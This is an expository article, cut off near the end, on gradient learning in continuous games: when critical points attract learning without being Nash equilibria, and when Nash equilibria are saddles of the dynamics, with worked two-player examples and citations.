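# Non-Nash critical points in gradient learning: how often they arise and what they mean

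## Gradient learning in games and the equilibria it is compared with

In gradient learning in games, several agents repeatedly adjust their behaviour, each in the direction that lowers its own loss. Engineers use it to train groups of reinforcement learning agents and generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. When two agents train together until neither changes any more, they have reached a Nash equilibrium only if each has found its best reply to the other.

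Gradient learning does not necessarily lead to a Nash equilibrium. It can converge to a point where at least one of the two agents would gain by moving alone. It can also move away from a Nash equilibrium, however close to it the agents start. Both mismatches come from the second derivatives of the agents' costs. When each agent controls a single number, the second derivatives needed to check for both mismatches fit in a two-by-two matrix.

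### Continuous games and gradient play

In a continuous game each of n players chooses a vector of real numbers xᵢ, which might be a price or the weights of a neural network. Player i wants a low value of its cost fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), a smooth function of everybody's choices. In gradient play, every player takes a small step down the slope of its own cost with respect to its own variables, all at the same time:

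xᵢ ← xᵢ − γᵢ ∇ᵢfᵢ(x)

Here ∇ᵢ is the derivative with respect to xᵢ only, and γᵢ is the player's step size. Each player treats the others as fixed, although they are updating too. A two-player game is zero-sum when f₂ = −f₁. Gradient play in such a game is called gradient descent ascent (GDA), because one player lowers a function f while the other raises it.

Many standard training methods have this form. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018, published in a SIAM journal in 2020), Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry list adversarial networks, gradient methods for bandit problems, and multi-agent policy gradient, in which each agent adjusts the parameters of its decision rule. Much of the theory still holds if each agent has only a noisy estimate of its gradient that is correct on average.

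Stacking the players' own gradients gives one long vector, ω(x) = (∇₁f₁(x), …, ∇ₙfₙ(x)). If all players use the same step size and it shrinks towards zero, the path of learning approaches a solution of the differential equation

ẋ = −ω(x),

where ẋ is the rate of change of the joint strategy. Most of the analysis concerns this flow, which is easier to handle than the steps themselves. A critical point is a joint strategy at which ω(x) = 0. Every player's own slope is flat there, so both the flow and gradient play stand still.

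### Which critical points are Nash equilibria

A joint strategy is a local Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its own cost by making a small change to its strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. The definition considers only small changes because the cost functions of neural networks have many local minima. A gradient method can find a nearby minimum but cannot detect a lower one elsewhere.

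Every local Nash equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space is a critical point, since a player whose cost had a nonzero slope could lower it by moving downhill. The converse fails because a player's slope can also be zero at a maximum of their cost. A differential Nash equilibrium is a critical point at which each player's cost curves strictly upward in all of that player's own directions (the matrix of second derivatives ∇ᵢ²fᵢ is positive definite for every i). As Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) recall in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, this condition guarantees a strict local Nash equilibrium, while every local Nash equilibrium in the interior must meet the weaker condition that no player's cost curves downward in any of that player's own directions. Only borderline cases meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one, such as the cost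 x⁴, which has a minimum at zero but no curvature there. In almost all smooth games, every local Nash equilibrium is a differential one.

### Which critical points attract learning

Whether learning converges to a critical point depends on the game Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of ω. Its diagonal blocks contain each player's own curvature, and its off-diagonal blocks describe how one player's move changes the slope another player faces. Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* that local Nash optimality concerns only the diagonal blocks, while the stability of gradient play depends on all of J.

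Close to a critical point, a small displacement δ obeys δ̇ = −Jδ to a good approximation. A component of δ that belongs to an eigenvalue λ of J therefore shrinks or grows like e^(−Re(λ)t), where Re(λ) is the real part of λ. If all eigenvalues have positive real part, every small displacement dies out and the point is an attractor: learning that starts nearby converges to it exponentially fast. If some real parts are positive and others negative, the point is a saddle of the dynamics, attracting along some directions and repelling along others. If all are negative it is a source, and repels in every direction. (Chasnov and colleagues write J with the opposite sign, so in their paper an attractor has eigenvalues with negative real part.)

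For two players with one variable each, nobody needs to compute the eigenvalues. Take the family of games that Mazumdar and colleagues use for their own examples:

f₁ = (a/2)x₁² + b x₁x₂  and  f₂ = (d/2)x₂² + c x₁x₂

Here ω = (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂), and J has rows (a, b) and (c, d). The two eigenvalues add up to the trace, a + d, and multiply to the determinant, ad − bc. If they are real, both are positive exactly when their sum and product are both positive. If they form a complex pair, their product is positive anyway and their sum is twice the common real part. So the origin attracts exactly when

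a + d > 0 and ad − bc > 0,

and a negative determinant means a saddle of the dynamics. The origin is a differential Nash equilibrium exactly when a > 0 and d > 0.

A case that passes both tests has a = 2, b = 1, c = −3 and d = 2, so that f₁ = x₁² + x₁x₂ and f₂ = x₂² − 3x₁x₂. Player 1's best reply to x₂ is −x₂/2 and player 2's best reply to x₁ is 3x₁/2, and these agree only at the origin. Each cost is an upward parabola in its owner's variable, with curvature 2, so the origin is a global Nash equilibrium. The trace is 4 and the determinant is 4 + 3 = 7, so the origin also attracts. With step size 0.1 and a start at (1, 1), gradient play moves to (0.7, 1.1), then (0.45, 1.09), then about (0.25, 1.01). Player 2 first raises x₂ because the best reply to x₁ = 1 is 1.5, then lowers it as x₁ falls. The eigenvalues are 2 ± i√3, and their imaginary part makes the path curl.

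The same eigenvalues determine how small a "small step" has to be. A step of size γ multiplies the component belonging to λ by 1 − γλ, which must have absolute value below 1 for the players to converge. Here this requires (1 − 2γ)² + 3γ² < 1, or γ < 4/7. With larger steps the players overshoot and spiral outwards, although the flow converges.

With more variables, the trace and determinant are no longer enough to classify a critical point. Mazumdar and colleagues argue that a differential Nash equilibrium with nonzero determinant must be either an attractor or a saddle of the dynamics, because a nonzero determinant rules out eigenvalues with zero real part. So (2022) marks that step "[why?]" in *Gradient play in smooth games*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, and the step does fail. A counterexample has three players in a ring, each with cost xᵢ²/2 + 2xᵢxᵢ₊₁. Each cost has second derivative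 1 in the player's own variable and the determinant is 9, but the eigenvalues are 3 and ±i√3, so by linear analysis the equilibrium is neither an attractor nor a strict saddle. The argument is sound for two players with one variable each, because a positive trace excludes a purely imaginary pair. The positive trace also means that a differential Nash equilibrium is never a source in any dimension.

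### Why a game flow is not a gradient flow

For a single learner, J is the matrix of second derivatives of one function, and it is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference. In a game, the entry in row 1, column 2 comes from f₁ and the entry in row 2, column 1 comes from f₂, so they need not be equal. They are equal everywhere only in a potential game, where each player's own gradient is a partial gradient of one shared function φ. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) defines potential games by the symmetry of J.

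When such a φ exists, gradient play with equal step sizes is ordinary gradient descent on φ, even if no player knows φ. Along the flow, φ falls at the rate |∇φ|², so the players can never return to a position they have left, which rules out cycles and chaos. For a single learner, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, studied functions whose critical points are all either local minima or have a direction of strictly downward curvature. They proved that gradient descent on such a function, from a random start and with a small enough constant step, converges with probability one to a local minimum, unless the function falls without limit.

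In a game flow, no quantity is guaranteed to keep decreasing. The simplest example is f₁ = xy and f₂ = −xy, where player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y. The flow is ẋ = −y, ẏ = x, which keeps x² + y² constant, so the players circle forever around the origin, which is a Nash equilibrium. With finite steps of size γ, each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + γ²), so the players spiral slowly away.

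Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, separate the two kinds of motion by writing J = S + A, with S symmetric and A antisymmetric. At any instant only S changes the distance to the critical point, while A turns the displacement without lengthening or shortening it. The turning still matters, since it can carry the players out of a direction in which S repels and into one in which S attracts. For two scalar players, Chasnov and colleagues make this exact. Let m be the average of the two own curvatures a and d, h half their difference, p = (b + c)/2 the symmetric part of the interaction and z = (c − b)/2 the rotational part. Then the determinant is

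ad − bc = m² + z² − h² − p².

Rotation helps make a point attracting, and symmetric interaction makes this harder. In the worked example, m = 2, z = −2, h = 0 and p = −1, which gives 4 + 4 − 0 − 1 = 7, as before.

The lack of symmetry leaves gradient play essentially unrestricted. *Smooth markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) shows that every continuous dynamical system arises as gradient play in some game. For a smooth system, one can build such a game by giving each coordinate its own player and choosing that player's cost so that its slope in that coordinate produces the desired motion. Mazumdar and colleagues mention the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a loop, as a two-player example and the chaotic Lorenz system as a three-player example.

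Requiring well-behaved costs does not help either. A single smooth cost that rises to infinity in every direction always has a minimum. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) constructs a two-player game in which both costs rise this way, but each player's own cost curves downward at the only critical point. Any algorithm that avoids such a point and stops only at critical points must either keep moving forever or run off to infinite cost. Letcher leaves open whether this happens in the large games that practitioners care about.

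### Terms that hide the difference

"Saddle point" has two senses in this literature. In a zero-sum game where x lowers f and y raises it, an interior Nash equilibrium is a saddle point of the payoff function f, because f is lowest there along x and highest along y. The saddle can be degenerate. If f = x², for example, the second player is indifferent and every point with x = 0 is an equilibrium. A saddle point of the dynamics is instead defined by the eigenvalues of J, which is the Hessian of f with the sign of the second player's row reversed because that player climbs f.

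An example from Chasnov and colleagues shows that a saddle of the payoff function can be a source of the learning dynamics. The function f = x²/2 − y²/8 has a saddle at the origin. The Jacobian J is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/4, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium and an attractor. Rotating the function by 60 degrees while keeping the players' axes fixed gives f = x²/32 + 11y²/32 − (5√3/16)xy. The origin is still a saddle of f, but the second player, who is trying to increase f, now gains by moving either way along y, so the origin is no longer a Nash equilibrium. The trace of J is now −5/8 and the determinant is 1/4, so learning spirals outwards.

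Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues define a stable fixed point as a critical point where J is invertible and S has no negative eigenvalue. The centre of the circling game xy is stable in this sense, even though it does not attract nearby trajectories.

The most misleading term is "first-order Nash equilibrium". *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) applies it to any point where no player can find an improvement from the slope of its own objective alone. Away from the boundary, this requires only that the gradients be zero, so every interior critical point counts. In the paper's example, f = −θ² + α² + 4θα, one player chooses θ between −1 and 1 to lower f, and the other chooses α between −2 and 2 to raise it. The origin is the only first-order Nash equilibrium, yet each player can gain there by moving alone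 in either direction.

The concept is useful because a first-order Nash equilibrium always exists when costs are smooth and strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex, whereas a local Nash equilibrium may not, as Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026) point out in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*. In their example, two players pick numbers between 0 and 1, and the first wants the squared difference to be large while the second wants it to be small. The second player gains by moving closer whenever the numbers differ, and the first gains by moving away whenever they coincide, so no local Nash equilibrium exists. Every coinciding pair is still a first-order Nash equilibrium. Convergence to a first-order Nash equilibrium therefore does not rule out that a player could gain by deviating. The name "quasi-Nash equilibrium", which *Existence of Solutions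 for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (2025) uses for the same first-order conditions, is less likely to mislead.

In some games, every critical point is a Nash equilibrium. This is true when each player's cost is convex in that player's own variables, because a zero gradient in those variables then implies a minimum. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption, the n-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared norm of each player's gradient in its own variables to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the amount by which the player could reduce its cost by switching to a best response. If the gradient is zero, the player therefore cannot reduce its cost by changing its own variables.

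### Two questions about learning and equilibrium

For games outside such classes, Mazumdar and colleagues ask whether all attractors of the learning process are equilibria of the game, and whether all equilibria are attractors. They note that much earlier work dealt with games whose structure excludes non-Nash critical points, so the only open question was whether learning converges.

In general games, a critical point can be an attractor without being a Nash equilibrium, or the reverse. The two-by-two case shows why. The Nash test, a > 0 and d > 0, does not involve the interaction terms b and c, but the attractor test depends on their product. If bc is negative enough, the origin can attract even though one player's own curvature is negative. If bc is positive and large enough, the origin repels along some direction even though both curvatures are positive.

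## Critical points that attract learning without being Nash equilibria

Learning can settle at a point that one player would gain by leaving even in a zero-sum game with one number per player. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, prove this with the function

f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy.

Player 1 chooses x to lower f, and player 2 chooses y to raise it. (What Daskalakis and Panageas call a "local min-max" point is a local Nash equilibrium.) Player 2's cost is −f, so the vector of the players' own slopes is

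ω = (−0.25x + 0.6y, −0.6x + y),

and both slopes are zero only at the origin. The game Jacobian J has rows (−0.25, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1). Its trace is 0.75 and its determinant is −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11, which gives the eigenvalues 0.55 and 0.20. Both are positive, so the origin attracts. Because the slopes are linear, it attracts from every starting point.

However, x = 0 is player 1's worst choice when y = 0. Player 1's cost is then −x²/8, which is highest at x = 0, so moving in either direction lowers it. Player 2 cannot gain by moving, since −f(0, y) = y²/2 is lowest at y = 0.

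### How one player's reply brings the other back

A step size of 1 makes the learning easy to follow by hand. The updates become x ← 1.25x − 0.6y and y ← 0.6x, so player 2 always moves to the best reply to the previous x. Suppose player 1 has drifted to x = 1 while player 2 is still at y = 0.

| Step | x | y | Slope of player 1's cost | Player 1's cost f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
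| 1 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.038 |

At step 0, the drift has lowered player 1's cost to −0.125, compared with 0 at the origin. The negative slope leads player 1 to increase x further. If player 2 never moved, x would grow by a quarter at every step.

But player 2 gains by moving y in the same direction as x. When x = 1, the value of y that raises f most is 0.6, and at that y the term 0.6xy raises f as x grows, which is worse for player 1. At step 1, player 1's own curvature contributes −0.31 to the slope and player 2's position contributes 0.36. The slope is now positive, so descent moves x back towards zero. As x falls, y follows one step late, so y stays slightly above the best reply to the current x and keeps pushing x back. In the long run, x and y both shrink by a fifth at each step.

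The same reasoning explains the two conditions for an attractor in the two-by-two games of the previous section, where f₁ = (a/2)x₁² + bx₁x₂ and f₂ = (d/2)x₂² + cx₁x₂. Let player 1 be at a maximum (a < 0) and player 2 at a minimum (d > 0). Player 2's best reply to x₁ is −(c/d)x₁, and at that reply player 1's slope is

(ad − bc)x₁/d.

A positive determinant therefore means that player 1 is pushed back towards the critical point once player 2 has fully replied. A positive trace, a + d > 0, means that player 2's own curvature, which pulls x₂ towards the reply, is stronger than the curvature that drives player 1 away.

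Swapping the two curvatures in the example shows why the second condition matters. With f = −x²/2 − y²/8 + 0.6xy, the determinant is still 0.11, but the trace is −0.75. Player 2's full reply, y = 2.4x, would still reverse player 1's slope. But player 1 moves away from the origin faster than player 2 adjusts, so the origin repels in every direction.

### Own curvature and interaction

In a zero-sum game, the interaction terms in the two players' rows of J are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the symmetric part S. S therefore contains only the players' own curvatures, and the antisymmetric part A contains all of the interaction. In the example, S is diagonal with entries −0.25 and 1, and A has rows (0, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0). The origin attracts when S and A act together, although S alone would make it a saddle of the dynamics, with x growing and y shrinking, and A alone would make the players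 circle forever.

The eigenvectors show how this is possible. If v is an eigenvector of J of length one, with eigenvalue λ, then v*Jv = λ, where v* is the conjugate transpose of v. The contribution of A to this product is purely imaginary, so

Re(λ) = v*Sv.

In a zero-sum game with one variable per player, the real part of each eigenvalue is therefore a weighted average of the two own curvatures. The example has the eigenvectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Squaring their entries gives the weights:

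0.64 × (−0.25) + 0.36 × 1 = 0.20 and 0.36 × (−0.25) + 0.64 × 1 = 0.55.

Without interaction, one eigenvector would lie along the x-axis, and player 1's negative curvature would have all the weight in it. The interaction tilts both eigenvectors, giving player 2's positive curvature enough weight in each to overcome player 1's negative curvature. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, therefore describe the antisymmetric part as "stabilizing such points".

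There is a limit to what interaction can do. The diagonal of A is zero, so the trace of J equals the sum of all the players' own curvatures, and at an attractor this sum must be positive. With one variable each, two players therefore cannot both be at a maximum. With two variables each, they can both have a direction in which they would gain. To build such a game, take two separate copies of the example and exchange the roles in the second:

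F = f(x, y) − f(u, v).

Player 1 chooses x and v to lower F, and player 2 chooses y and u to raise it. Each copy converges to zero as before, so the origin attracts learning. But player 1 could lower F by changing x alone, and player 2 could raise it by changing u alone, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium.

A critical point is non-Nash if a player's cost curves downward in even one direction that the player controls. In a zero-sum game that Chasnov and colleagues analyse, player 1's cost has curvature −1 in one variable and 5 in the other, yet the origin still attracts learning. For a network with millions of weights, "non-Nash" may likewise mean that the loss curves downward in very few directions.

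Every non-Nash attractor of a zero-sum game is a saddle of the payoff function f. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry regard every saddle that is not a local Nash equilibrium as a candidate, and add that local minima and maxima of f could also attract, but the eigenvalues of J rule these out. J = DH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f and D is diagonal with entries 1 for player 1's variables and −1 for player 2's. An attractor needs an invertible J, and therefore an invertible H. At a local minimum, H is then positive definite, and J has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix H^(1/2)DH^(1/2). By Sylvester's law of inertia, that matrix has as many negative eigenvalues as D, one for each of player 2's variables, so learning leaves the point. At a local maximum, the same argument gives one negative eigenvalue for each of player 1's variables.

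### Two families of games, and why small changes do not remove the problem

Mazumdar and colleagues show that non-Nash attractors occur in whole families of games. Their general-sum family consists of the two-by-two games above with

a > 0, d < 0, a > −d and ad > bc.

Here player 2 is at a maximum. Since ad is negative, the last condition requires b and c to have opposite signs and bc to be larger in magnitude than ad. One player then wants the two players' numbers to have the same sign, and the other wants them to have opposite signs.

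The previous section's example of an attracting Nash equilibrium had a = 2, b = 1, c = −3 and d = 2. We can turn it into a member of this family by lowering player 2's own curvature d and keeping the other values fixed. The trace is 2 + d and the determinant is 2d + 3, so the origin attracts as long as d > −1.5, but it stops being a Nash equilibrium once d is negative. At d = −1, for instance, the trace and the determinant are both 1 and learning converges, although player 2 is at a maximum. Convergence slows as d falls, since the real part of the eigenvalues goes from 2 at d = 2 to 1 at d = 0 and 0.5 at d = −1. But nothing abrupt happens at d = 0, so an observer who saw only the players' paths could not tell that the origin was no longer a Nash equilibrium.

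The zero-sum family has the payoff function f = (a/2)x² + bxy + (e/2)y², with

a > e > 0 and b² > ae.

Player 2 wants to raise f but is at a minimum of f in y. Setting a = 1, e = 0.25 and b = 0.6 gives the worked example with the players' roles swapped.

For two players with one variable each, Chasnov and colleagues give the exact condition. In the earlier notation (m and h for the average and half-difference of the own curvatures, p and z for the symmetric and rotational interaction), a critical point attracts without being a differential Nash equilibrium exactly when

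0 < m ≤ |h| and m² + z² > h² + p².

The condition m ≤ |h| means that one player's own curvature is zero or negative. The rest of the condition then implies that z² > p², which is equivalent to bc < 0, so b and c must have opposite signs in every such game. If the two players have equal curvatures, h is zero, so the condition on m cannot hold and every attractor is a Nash equilibrium.

Apart from the borderline case of zero curvature, these conditions are all strict inequalities, so small changes to the costs do not remove the phenomenon. Because J is invertible at an attractor, a slight change to the costs moves the critical point slightly but does not destroy it. The eigenvalues vary continuously with the costs, so their real parts stay positive, and a strictly negative own curvature stays negative. In the worked example, the interaction coefficient can be any value above 0.5 instead of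 0.6. Player 1's own curvature can be anywhere between −0.36 and 0. Adding a term 0.01x to f moves the critical point to about (−0.09, −0.05) and leaves its character unchanged. Games drawn at random from a distribution that covers such a region will therefore have non-Nash attractors with positive probability.

Gradient learning converges to a non-Nash attractor from a whole neighbourhood of starting points. By contrast, a single learner using gradient descent stops at a strict maximum of its loss only if it starts exactly there, and any noise dislodges it. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, show that learning in some zero-sum games converges to non-Nash points, which they call "spurious", from a set of starting points with positive volume. In these games, the players control the inputs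 of smooth functions, and the outputs enter an ordinary bilinear game.

Noise in the gradients does not solve the problem either, since the point attracts from every side. Mazumdar and colleagues consider Morse–Smale games, whose flow has only finitely many rest points and cycles, all robust to small changes. Learning in these games converges with probability one to a stable rest point or cycle if the strategy space is bounded and has no edges, the noise is suitable, and the steps shrink suitably. That rest point may still not be a Nash equilibrium.

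### Games in which every attractor is a Nash equilibrium

In a potential game the problem cannot arise, as Mazumdar and colleagues prove in a few lines. Let x* be an attractor of a game with potential φ. At x*, J is the matrix of second derivatives of φ, so it is symmetric and has real eigenvalues. At an attractor they are all positive, and for a symmetric matrix this implies vᵀJv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. Now choose a v whose entries are zero except in player i's own variables. The product reduces to

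vᵢᵀ(∇ᵢ²fᵢ)vᵢ > 0,

which means that player i's cost curves upward in all of that player's own directions. The same holds for every player, so x* is a differential Nash equilibrium.

The attractor is a strict local minimum of φ. When one player moves alone, its cost changes by exactly as much as φ does, so any small move makes that player worse off.

The proof does not extend to other games because it infers vᵀJv > 0 from positive eigenvalues, which requires J to be symmetric. In the worked example, both eigenvalues are positive, but v = (1, 0) gives vᵀJv = −0.25, which is player 1's own curvature.

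A zero-sum game does not necessarily have this problem. Some zero-sum games are also potential games, such as Balduzzi and colleagues' example with costs x² + y² and −(x² + y²), which has the potential x² − y². Player 2's cost is at a maximum at the origin, as player 1's is in the worked example. But here neither player's move affects the other's slope, so player 1's moves cannot push player 2 back to the origin, and y grows without limit.

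Non-Nash critical points also cannot attract learning if each player's cost is convex in that player's own variables, because every critical point is then a Nash equilibrium. In *Bessel Function Analysis of Nesterov's ODE in N-Player Quadratic Games*, Paek (2026) uses this assumption to treat the rest points of an accelerated form of gradient play as Nash equilibria.

The classic treatment of such games is by Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. (Rosen's players maximise payoffs, hence "concave".) Rosen also proves that in a strictly concave game the equilibrium is unique and that a system of differential equations for the players' strategies converges to it from anywhere. That result needs more than convexity in each player's own variables. In terms of costs, and with equal weight on all players, the condition is

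(ω(x) − ω(x′))ᵀ(x − x′) > 0

for every two different joint strategies x and x′. This is strict monotonicity, and it restricts the interaction as well as the own curvatures. The circling game with costs xy and −xy does not meet the condition, although each cost is linear, and therefore convex, in its owner's variable.

### "Stable" points that are always Nash

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every stable fixed point is a local Nash equilibrium, while Mazumdar and colleagues give examples of stable points that are not. These results can seem contradictory.

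The two groups define stability differently. Balduzzi and colleagues call a fixed point stable, as defined earlier, if S has no negative eigenvalues at the point or close to it. The players' own curvatures are diagonal blocks of S, so they cannot be negative either, and the point therefore has the Nash property. They call a fixed point unstable if S has only negative eigenvalues. The origin in the worked example is neither, because S has eigenvalues −0.25 and 1 there, and they explicitly leave such points to later work. Mazumdar and colleagues instead use the eigenvalues of the whole matrix J.

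*Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (2026), which deals with players who can move only in certain directions, treats stability as a property of the coupled dynamics "rather than playerwise optimality". It counts a stable point as a Nash equilibrium only if the point also meets separate second-order conditions.

The term "local Nash equilibrium" can mislead in a similar way. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) uses it for first-order Nash equilibria, which include the origin of the worked example. The paper proves that in some zero-sum games on a box, no continuous deterministic learning process that is stationary at every such point can make the set of all these points a stable global attractor. That set may contain points that a player would gain by leaving, so the result does not directly concern Nash equilibria in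 the stricter sense.

### Are these points artefacts of the algorithm?

Mazumdar and colleagues consider convergence to non-Nash attractors undesirable and suggest that such points are "artifacts of the players' algorithms". Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry make the stronger claim that these points "arise solely due to the gradient dynamics".

The argument starts from the premise that a joint strategy solves a game only if no player can gain by deviating alone. At a non-Nash attractor, some player can. According to the argument, that player stays only because it follows its gradient, so the outcome is explained by the learning rule rather than the players' interests.

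By definition, some player at such a point can gain by deviating alone, borderline cases aside. The claim that only the gradient rule keeps the player there is partly right. If player 1 in the worked example takes steps five times as large as player 2's, the trace becomes −0.25 and the origin repels, although the costs are the same. Mahesh and colleagues prove a more general result for learners whose joint update is multiplied by a symmetric positive-definite matrix. A differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game attracts under every such matrix. If some player's cost curves strictly downward at an attractor, S has eigenvalues of both signs there, and some such matrix makes the point unstable.

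Still, "solely" is too strong. The entries of A are second derivatives of the players' costs, and player 2 follows x because doing so raises f. Each player's reason to react therefore comes from the game, while the learning rule determines how fast they react. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry themselves show that three other gradient-based methods can also converge to such points.

The most important premise is that unilateral deviation is the right test. In the worked example, moving from x = 0 to x = 1 lowers player 1's cost from 0 to −0.125 if player 2 stays at 0. If player 2 instead responds with the best reply, y = 0.6, player 1's cost is 0.055, so player 1 would have done better to stay. The test is appropriate when the other player cannot react in time, as with sealed bids, or when one network's weights stay frozen after training. During training, both players keep adjusting, so the other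 player will respond to a deviation. This is why some authors interpret such points as solutions of a game in which one player moves first.

Calling convergence undesirable also presupposes something better to converge to. The worked example has no local Nash equilibrium, which Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry assume is the best that players who do not cooperate can hope for. The origin is the only critical point, and for any fixed y player 1 can lower its cost without limit. There is still no local Nash equilibrium if both numbers are confined to the interval from −1 to 1. Player 1's cost curves downward in x, so its minimum is at an end of the interval. But if x = 1, player 2 replies with 0.6, player 1's slope becomes 0.11, and player 1 gains by moving inwards. The same happens at x = −1 with the signs reversed. A learning rule that stopped only at local Nash equilibria would therefore never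 stop in this game.

The objection is stronger when the game also has Nash equilibria. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry construct a zero-sum game with three local Nash equilibria and one non-Nash attractor. Gradient descent ascent can converge to any of the four, depending on where the players start.

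## Nash equilibria that are saddle points of the learning dynamics

Gradient play can also leave a Nash equilibrium at which each player's cost curves strictly upward in that player's own variable. Consider the game

f₁ = x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂  and  f₂ = x₂²/2 + 2x₁x₂.

If x₂ = 0, player 1's cost is x₁²/2, which is lowest at x₁ = 0. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2, and the origin is a global Nash equilibrium. The game Jacobian J has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Its eigenvalues are 3, in the direction (1, 1), and −1, in the direction (1, −1), so under the flow the sum x₁ + x₂ shrinks while the difference x₁ − x₂ grows. The origin is therefore a Nash saddle, meaning a Nash equilibrium that is a saddle of the dynamics.

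With step size 0.1, each step multiplies the sum by 0.7 and the difference by 1.1. From a start at (1, 0.8), this gives:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.28 | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.68 |

The players come closest to the origin at step 6, at a distance of about 0.29, and then move away permanently. By step 20, both players' costs are well below their equilibrium value of zero.

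The players leave the equilibrium because each player's best reply is twice as large as the other's deviation. Player 1's best reply to x₂ is −2x₂, and player 2's best reply to x₁ is −2x₁. If player 2 drifts to 0.1, player 1's best reply is −0.2, and player 2's best reply to that is 0.4.

In the general family f₁ = (a/2)x₁² + bx₁x₂ and f₂ = (d/2)x₂² + cx₁x₂, with a and d positive, the best replies have slopes −b/a and −c/d. The origin is a Nash saddle when the product of these slopes exceeds 1, that is, when

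bc > ad.

Using different step sizes does not make the saddle point stable, because it multiplies each row of J by a positive number and a negative determinant stays negative. Similarly, Chasnov and colleagues prove that for two players with one variable each, a Nash equilibrium that attracts at one ratio of step sizes attracts at every ratio.

When b = c, as in the opening example, the game is also a potential game. Mazumdar and colleagues use this case to show that potential games can have Nash saddles, although all attractors in such games are Nash equilibria. The potential is φ = x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + 2x₁x₂. From the origin, it rises along both axes, the only directions the Nash condition concerns, but falls along the diagonal (t, −t), where φ = −t².

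### Two drivers on a narrow road

A familiar Nash saddle arises when two drivers approach each other and must each choose a side. Each has a cost of 1 if one keeps left and the other keeps right, and no cost if they follow the same rule. Let them keep left with probabilities ½ + x₁ and ½ + x₂. The expected cost of each is then the probability that they choose differently,

½ − 2x₁x₂.

If one driver picks a side by tossing a coin, the other's expected cost is ½ on either side, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to toss coins. But J has rows (0, −2) and (−2, 0), with eigenvalues 2 and −2, so this equilibrium is a saddle point. Once both drivers slightly favor the same side, each gains by choosing it more often, and learning takes them to the convention of always keeping to that side.

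The coin toss is a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose their actions at random. It is not a differential Nash equilibrium, because each driver's cost is linear in that driver's own probability and so has no curvature. The same is true of every equilibrium in which all players give positive probability to all their actions. At these equilibria the diagonal blocks of J are zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have positive real part. Gradient play is therefore never attracted to such an equilibrium in the strict sense. At best the players circle around it, as in the game with costs xy and −xy.

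The drivers' difficulty also arises under rules other than gradient steps. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) considers a large population playing a symmetric game. A "myopic adjustment dynamic" is any sufficiently regular rule that rests at Nash equilibria and never moves the population towards strategies that do worse on average against its current behaviour. If a share ½ + y of drivers keeps left, with y > 0, then keeping left is the better choice, so no such rule can reduce y and the population cannot return to an even split.

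Du connects this to an older result about the index of an equilibrium, which is either +1 or −1 and is calculated from the payoffs. In almost all games the indices sum to +1, and a myopic rule can stabilise only equilibria with index +1. This rules out roughly half of all equilibria, including the coin toss. Du also proves that in almost all symmetric two-player games, some myopic rule stabilises every equilibrium with index +1. One exception is a coordination game with three equally good conventions. Its even mixture has index +1, but every myopic rule raises the game's potential (here a quantity to be maximised) and so leads away from the mixture.

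The drivers' game has strategic complements: the more one driver leans left, the more the other gains by leaning left. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of learning algorithms that set prices and place bids, lists this property among the conditions under which learning is known to converge. The drivers do converge, but to one of the two conventions rather than to the saddle. Every game in the two-by-two family with a Nash saddle also has strategic complements, because b and c must have the same sign. If both are negative, reversing the sign of one player's variable makes them positive.

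### When both players would gain by leaving together

In the opening example, neither player gains by moving alone. But if they move together along (t, −t), both costs become

t²/2 − 2t² = −1.5t².

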